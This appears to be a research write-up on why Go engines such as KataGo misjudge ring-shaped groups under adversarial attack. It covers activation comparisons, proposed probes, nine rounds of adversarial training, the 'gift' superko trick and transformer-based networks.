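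Go programmers have proposed a more direct remedy, called chain pooling. A chain-pooling layer would take the maximum or the sum of a channel over all the stones in a solidly connected group and give the result to every stone in the group. In the toy model, a sum would include each stone once and give 3 for both the ring and the chain. It would also need only one step, instead of passing partial counts through dozens of layers. An empty point that touches two stones of the group would still need a correction for double counting.

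Supporters of the idea hoped it would help networks judge large groups and long capturing races, and perhaps make liberty inputs unnecessary. They also considered letting the network determine how strongly groups are connected, so that it could pool across links that the opponent can't break. It was unclear whether graphics processors could run such a layer efficiently, or whether it would help at all.

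Chain pooling would also be a good test of Wu's explanation. Researchers could train two similar networks on the same ordinary games, one with chain pooling and one without, and compare how well they judge rings. If only the network without it misjudged rings, passing counts from stone to stone would probably be the cause. If both did, the result would be harder to interpret, since the network with chain pooling might still have learned to pass counts in its other layers. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

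### Ring positions inside KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* contains the only easy-to-find published analysis of a network's internals on this problem. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's 40-block network, without search, on pairs of positions, one with a closed ring and one with an open ring. They compared the activations layer by layer but did not fit probes or patch activations.

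The clearest difference appeared in layer 26, where two of the 256 channels, labelled M4 and K15, had different values across the entire board. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The researchers checked the same channels in four pairs of positions:

| Pair | Status of the ring | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, closed and cut | Dead | Clear |
| From a real game, closed and cut | Dead | Clear |
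| Based on an adversary game, closed and not yet closed | Alive | Visible but weaker |
| From the same game, already cut on both boards | No closed ring | Nothing unusual |

The last pair is a control, in which the researchers moved one stone without affecting the ring or the state of the game. The two channels no longer stood out, so the difference isn't a reaction to just any small edit. M4 and K15 also stood out when the researchers ran the same closed ring through the original network and a later one trained on rings. In the position they examined, the two networks' activations were similar until about layer 11 and differed strongly from about layer 21.

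These channels may reflect the misjudgement rather than cause it. In the first two pairs, the network's estimate of the winner changes greatly when the ring opens, so any channel that helps to represent the winner should change too. In the control pair, the estimate should change little. The sign of the difference also depended on whose turn it was, as it would for a channel that represents whether the player to move is winning. The researchers doubt that the problem starts at layer 26, since the two networks begin to differ earlier.

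The pattern also doesn't look like a count passing around a ring. Such a count should be highest on the ring's own stones, but M4 and K15 differ at every point of the board. A global pooling layer could cause this by adding the same amount everywhere, based on a local evaluation of the ring. If so, the count would have to be in earlier layers, where it might be too small or spread over too many channels for the comparison to detect.

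The depth is compatible with Wu's explanation. In a ring of 40 stones, clockwise and anticlockwise counts would first overlap after 21 convolutions, in about the 11th block. But the timing depends on the length of the ring and on when the network starts counting. Many other computations also need about ten blocks to combine information from across the board.

### How to test for a circulating count

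As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a study that probes or patches a network's activations on cyclic positions. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Du wrote that she had not studied the cyclic attack. She added that a group in a research programme at Redwood had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but did not get very far. She expected that getting a rough idea of why the attack works would not be very hard.

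A researcher could test Wu's explanation by fitting a linear probe for the number of eyes on ordinary groups without large loops, then applying it to matched pairs of closed and cut rings. If the explanation is right, the predicted count should settle at the true number on the cut ring but keep rising from block to block on the closed ring. If the network double-counts literal or fighting liberties instead of eyes, a probe for one of those should show the rise. If a probe gives the correct count on both boards in every block while the network still misjudges the closed ring, that would be evidence against double-counting.

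The difference should also spread along the stones. On a long, winding ring, two stones can be close on the board but far apart along the group. If the network passes counts from stone to stone, cutting the ring near one of them should affect the other later, after the change has travelled along the group. If the network recognises the enclosed area in some other way, the change could reach both at about the same time.

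Patching could then show whether the network uses the count. The researcher would run the network on the closed ring and, from one layer onward, replace the activations at one point with those from the cut board. In the toy model, replacing the corner stone from layer 60 onward corrects the next stone's count, and the correction moves along one stone per layer. By layer 80, no stone's count includes any liberty more than once. If the replacement starts at layer 70, only ten stones have a corrected count by layer 80, and the other nine still have a count of 12.

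A cut anywhere on the ring should work about as well, because any cut stops the circulation. Replacing the activations at a point inside the ring should do much less, unless the network treats the enclosed area as an eye. The researcher would also need to patch a point away from the ring as a control, since in later layers the activations at every point can contain information about who is winning. Patching only the channels that the probe relies on would reduce this problem. If the count fell and KataGo's estimate of the winner moved most of the way to its value for the cut board, the network would be using an inflated count to judge the ring. If the count fell but the estimate stayed the same, the double-counting would be real but would not explain why KataGo loses.

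## What retraining and a new architecture reveal about the cause

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues tested two suspected causes by training networks with different data or a different architecture. If KataGo misjudges rings because they are rare in its training games, adding ring positions should correct the error. If convolutions cause the error, a network without them should judge rings correctly. Cyclic attacks still beat all the networks they tested, but the details of these failures help narrow down the cause.

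### Ring positions in KataGo's training

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written ring positions based on the original adversary's attack. Go players online then found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them. KataGo still plays both sides, but starting with an endangered ring gives the network examples of what happens to one, which ordinary self-play rarely provides.

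The network learned to beat the attack that had supplied the positions. By December 2023 it no longer lost to the original adversary, which had won 97% of its games against the 2022 network. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the newer networks. The table gives the win rates of these adversaries, which used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
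|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift (no ring) | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network already plays better than any human at 64 visits per move.

In February 2024, KataGo also began training on positions from both attacks on the December network. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then found another attack by further training an older ring adversary for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the computing used to train the May 2024 network. Including all of the adversary's earlier training, the figure is still only 9%.

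The ring positions did make KataGo harder to attack. The adversary that beat the December network built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary's shapes varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training had made many of the other variants ineffective. The next adversary used a larger, oblong ring. *Positional adversarial training* follows one of its games against the May 2024 network, which used 65,536 visits per move. KataGo made the losing move when it completed the ring on move 198, and the adversary captured the ring 35 moves later.

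Pelrine also learned to beat the December network without computer help. He needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits with the first kind of ring, but won at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring. In the 512-visit game, he threatened to cut off part of KataGo's ring. KataGo avoided connecting, which would have lost the whole ring, but then missed its last chance to save it, which was to capture some of the stones inside. The network, or the search, therefore seems to judge some threats to a ring correctly and not others.

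### An error that needs no ring

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. In the diagram below, X marks KataGo's stones and O marks the adversary's. The top row is the edge of the board, and *a* and *b* are empty points.

```
O a X b X
O O O X X
```

Suppose White's group has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live. Black can prevent an eye here, because if White plays *a*, Black connects at *b*. But KataGo, playing Black, sometimes plays *a* itself. Its two stones then have only one liberty, at *b*, so White plays there and captures both. Black could capture the white stone at *b* by playing between *a* and *b*, but the positional superko rule forbids this because it would restore the position from before Black played *a*. Black has to play elsewhere, and White fills the point between *a* and *b*. White then has an eye at *a*, and the group lives.

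If Black could first make a threat elsewhere that White had to answer, the board would be different and the recapture would be legal. The adversary therefore needs a position with few such threats. Even without the superko rule, Black would gain nothing from the gift.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones on move 206, when doing so was still harmless. The same mistake revived a dead group on move 344 and another on move 366, which put the adversary ahead. The attack's success drops sharply once KataGo searches more than about 1,000 visits per move, because the whole sequence is so short. After Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training, it lost none of 200 games to this adversary at 512 visits.

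Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions hardly depend on which superko rule is in force. The same shape occurs in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift is harmless. He suspects that the network learned that the shape is harmless but did not learn the rare exception. Older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the problem is not a side effect of training on rings.

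The gift attack shows that a rare exception can cause a serious error even when all the important stones are close together. Neither the distance information must travel nor a loop in a group can explain this error. That makes rarity a more plausible cause of the ring error, although the two errors may have different causes.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's ring positions came from a few known attacks, so perhaps the network needed more of them. Tseng and colleagues tested this, starting with KataGo's 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the network against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved network. The network played 18% of its games against the adversary, a far larger share than ring games made up in KataGo's own training. It played the rest against itself to maintain its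 general strength.

After nine rounds, the network won most games against every adversary it had trained against, provided it could search at least 16 visits per move. The researchers then trained a ninth adversary against this network. The new adversary won 59% of games when the network searched 4,096 visits per move and 42% when it searched 65,536, although the adversary had practised only against searches of up to 512 visits.

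The network kept most of its general strength. At 4,096 visits, its estimated Elo rating was 107 points below the 2022 network's, but still far above any human's.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they used different shapes. The first encouraged the network to build a ring with an eye around a small living group. The second put a very large group inside the ring. The seventh and eighth used ko fights inside it, and the ninth used a small diamond of stones that left the ring almost as small as possible. These differences hardly matter to a human, because the defence is usually to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

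If the network had learned to count each liberty and eye only once, it should also have coped with most of these changes. It didn't, which suggests that training corrected its judgement of particular kinds of ring without replacing the underlying rule. The networks also remained weak at very low visit counts, even against the adversaries they had trained against. Near the end of its training, the final network won 74% of games against the eighth adversary at 8 visits per move and about 97% at 300. Much of the improvement at higher visit counts therefore depended on search.

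Games against a trained adversary don't show how often a network misjudges rings in general. An adversary looks for one weakness and repeats it, so a network could judge 99 out of 100 kinds of ring correctly and still lose most of its games to an adversary that had found the hundredth. Some kinds of ring may also require a longer search to save, even if the network evaluates them just as accurately. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to test the network without search on a fixed set of rings that it had not trained on. The set would need to vary the ring's size, eyes, liberties and inner group one at a time.

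Some evidence suggests that different networks share some, but not all, of the remaining weaknesses. The ninth adversary also won 66% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits, and 36% at 4,096, without any training against it. That network had a different convolutional design and had learned from different ring positions. In the other direction, the ring adversary trained against the December network won only 5% of games against the final network from the nine rounds.

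A failed attack is also weak evidence that a network is safe. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries did poorly when the networks used a substantial amount of search, but the ninth adversary beat those networks. The earlier adversaries had probably become stuck on poor strategies. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

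They also trained two adversaries against the final network without using the networks from earlier rounds. At 512 visits, these won 81% and 91% of their games, but at 4,096 visits only 4% and 5%. The first used bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap between them:

```
X . X
X . X
```

If White plays on one of the points in the gap, Black connects on the other, so White normally can't separate the two pairs. The adversary led the network to build a ring that contained several of these connections and then threatened to cut one. The network completed that connection, and the adversary captured the entire ring on its next move.

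As with the rings one stone short of closing, Wu's counting explanation works here only if the count also crosses secure gaps. But the network might have misjudged the position for another reason, such as a tendency to always defend the joint.

Ring size seems to be only one of several features that affect whether a network judges a ring correctly. The attack on the May 2024 network used larger rings, but the final successful attack in the nine-round experiment used a nearly minimal inner group.

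### A transformer that learned only from its own games

In the third experiment, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every patch use information from every other patch. The strongest version had 16 layers and about 29 million weights. It kept KataGo's output heads and input planes, including the liberty counts up to three.

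The researchers trained the network entirely on games between transformers, so it could not have learned the error from KataGo's games. They started with 4 layers, then moved to 8 and then to 16, first training each larger version on the games of the smaller ones.

The transformer was weaker than KataGo but still very strong. At 32,768 visits per move, it had an estimated Elo rating of 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. *Vision transformer* describes three games the network played against professionals at 65,536 visits. It won two and lost the other after misplaying the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that had also troubled early versions of KataGo. KataGo had improved in this opening by training on selected positions, but the transformer had not had this training.

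The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. A version trained against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. He found this the easiest of his attacks on the retrained and redesigned networks.

For comparison, the researchers trained a 10-block convolutional network by much the same method. The adversary tuned to the transformer also beat this network often, so the weakness it exploited is not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and more so as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers are slightly better at handling rings.

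The early 6-block KataGo network sometimes saved rings by accident, and the networks may have stopped doing this as they learned to avoid wasted moves. That could explain the increase even if their judgement of rings didn't get worse.

An edited position gives more direct evidence that the transformer's error depended on whether the ring was closed, as it did for KataGo's convolutional networks. The researchers built a position on an 11 by 11 board that contained a closed ring and was winning for Black. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's win rate at 79.9% on average over ten trials. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, Black was still winning, and the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged even the closed ring correctly, putting White's win rate at 6.5%.

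### Can a transformer make the same counting mistake?

The experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without convolutions. This does not establish the broader conclusion Tseng and colleagues draw, that convolutions do not cause the weakness. A convolutional network could still make the error by passing counts between neighbouring points, while a transformer makes it in some other way. The transformer could also double-count.

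Attention gives the network direct access to information from distant parts of the board, but the network must still compute which stones belong to the same group. Two black stones on opposite sides of the board may belong to one long group or to two separate ones, depending only on the stones between them.

A transformer could count a cyclic group's liberties correctly. Suppose every stone starts with its own number, and in each layer it takes the smallest number among itself and the stones it connects to. Eventually all the stones in a group have the same number. Going around a ring a second time changes nothing, because the smallest number stays the same. The network could then count each liberty next to the stones with that number exactly once.

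But it could also learn a faster version of the faulty count. In the previous section's toy model, the ring has 20 stones and three liberties. Let c(i, t) be the count at stone i after t steps, starting with the liberties next to that stone. If each stone can take in a count from farther around the ring at every step, the rule could be

c(i, t + 1) = c(i, t) + c(i + 2^t, t)

Each count covers two stones after one step, and the number doubles with every further step. After five steps it covers 32 stones, but the ring has only 20, so the network counts 12 of them twice. After six steps it covers 64, which is three full laps and four extra stones, so the count is at least 9 when it should be 3. The clockwise count in the convolutional version needed 60 layers to reach 9. If an enemy stone cuts the ring, the count stops there and the error disappears.

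No one has shown that the transformer counts this way, and it might instead mistake the space inside the ring for an eye. The example shows only that access to the whole board doesn't prevent double-counting. The third experiment is therefore stronger evidence that convolutions aren't necessary for the error than it is against Wu's counting explanation. Repeating the proposed probes and patches on the transformer would show whether its error resembles KataGo's internally.

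### A hybrid network with fewer errors

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* seems at first to give the opposite result. The researchers used the two 10-block networks from their ladder test, one convolutional and one a hybrid with some transformer blocks. They added an ownership output to each and tested it on 24 games in which the original adversary had attacked KataGo with a ring.

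On a scale from −1 to 1, the average squared error in judging the rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. The first figure is very high, since a network that was certain and wrong every time would have an error of 4. The second is not good either, since a network that always answered 0 would have an error of 1. A network that was certain every time and wrong about a quarter of the time would also have an error of about 1, so the average doesn't show whether the hybrid was usually right or mostly unsure.

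The original adversary also played both networks from positions taken from these games, with 30 games from each of the 24 openings. It won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. The researchers did not train a new adversary against either network.

This makes the results easier to reconcile with the pure transformer's. The original adversary rarely beat that network either, and it won often only after further training. A new adversary might find rings that the hybrid misjudges, as one did for every network that Tseng and colleagues attacked.

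The hybrid's lower error still suggests that attention can help. Both networks learned from the same million human games, so the difference isn't due to the training data. But the convolutional network's limited depth may account for part of it, as in the ladder test, so a comparison with a 40-block network would be more informative for KataGo.

### Data, self-play and depth

The remaining explanations overlap, because self-play produces few cyclic groups and a deeper network might need fewer examples of them. But the experiments affect the plausibility of each explanation differently.

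Scarce data is the best supported of the three explanations. Networks with different architectures misjudge rings, and all of them trained on games in which rings are rare. Adding particular rings to the training made known attacks succeed much less often. When KataGo first trained on rings, the original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. KataGo improved faster when Wu added positions from the later ring attack, which suggests that the network could build on what it had already learned.

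A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Between the start of this training and May 2024, KataGo produced about 1.26 billion training positions. If 0.08% of them came from games that started with rings, that is about a million positions, and the actual number is probably higher because the share increased. A human can learn the defence from a few examples. The nine-round experiment used an even larger share of games against ring attacks and still did not produce a general defence.

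Variety is probably more important than quantity. Responding to the results, Wu pointed out that there are an enormous number of kinds of ring fight. A ring can have no eye, a small eye or a large one. The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring can be solid or have gaps, it may or may not be racing against a group outside, and there may or may not be a ko. These features give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, before counting differences in size, liberties and shape. Wu thinks each adversary finds one or two weaknesses somewhat arbitrarily and has little reason to look for more. If so, nine rounds would cover only a small part of the possibilities.

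This explains why the networks need more data but not why they generalise so poorly. Ordinary capturing races also come in an enormous number of forms, and networks learn to judge most of them. Wu argues that self-play covers ordinary races reasonably well, but what the network learns from them does not carry over well enough to rings. Double-counting would cause this failure, but so would simply memorising many local patterns that don't apply to rings.

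Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play could also contribute by giving an engine little incentive to explore. If neither player tries to capture rings, neither learns to defend them, and both can keep a method of judging groups that fails against other opponents. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo share the weakness, which fits this explanation.

The error can also arise without self-play. The convolutional network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* learned from human games and still misjudged rings badly. Rings are rare in human games too, so self-play may matter mainly because it rarely produces them. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying methods in Go that train against a varied population of opponents or search directly for strategies that no opponent can exploit. A network trained that way would be a useful test.

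Limited depth is less plausible as the main cause. The 40-block convolutional network has enough layers to carry information across the board several times. The transformer has only 16 layers, so it might be too shallow to follow a large ring. But rings should be easier to follow on smaller boards, and the tuned adversary still beat the transformer on boards as small as 13 by 13. The original adversary beats the 2022 convolutional network on boards down to 12 by 12. Tseng and colleagues conclude that adding a few layers probably wouldn't help, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would. If the network double-counts, extra layers could make the error larger by letting the count go around the ring more times.

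The networks therefore most likely misjudge rings because rings are too rare and too varied for ordinary training to correct a rule that works on other groups. Convolutions may make such a rule easier to learn, but a network can learn it without them. A more controlled experiment would train several small networks on the same number of ring positions, varying only the number of kinds of ring. If variety is the main problem, the networks trained on more kinds should do better on entirely new ones. If they improved only on the kinds in their training data, the training or the architecture would have to change in some other way.

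### KataGo since May 2024

The tests by Tseng and colleagues end with a network from May 2024, so they don't show whether KataGo's current networks still misjudge rings. KataGo began releasing stronger convolutional networks with 28 blocks and 512 channels that month, but the researchers did not attack them. KataGo made a larger change in the summer of 2026, when it moved to transformers.

AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis based on KataGo, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new transformer network gives stronger analysis, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The announcement gives no results for rings, and a network can improve in ordinary fights without improving in ring fights, as KataGo did for years before 2022.

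It is reasonable to expect some improvement, because KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year by May 2024 and may have continued since. Its transformers could also benefit from combining attention with this training, which the transformer in the third experiment never had. But that experiment makes it unlikely that the new architecture alone solves the problem, and KataGo has repeatedly learned to beat one ring attack and then lost to the next.

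A network could beat the old adversaries and still have the weakness. A better first test would give KataGo's current network pairs of closed and cut rings, with one visit per position, and check whether its estimates still change when the winner stays the same. The pairs should include rings from all the known attacks and kinds of ring that no adversary has used. KataGo's networks are public, and this test would need far less computing than training another adversary. If the network passed, researchers would still need to train a new adversary against it, because a fixed set of positions could miss rings that the network misjudges.
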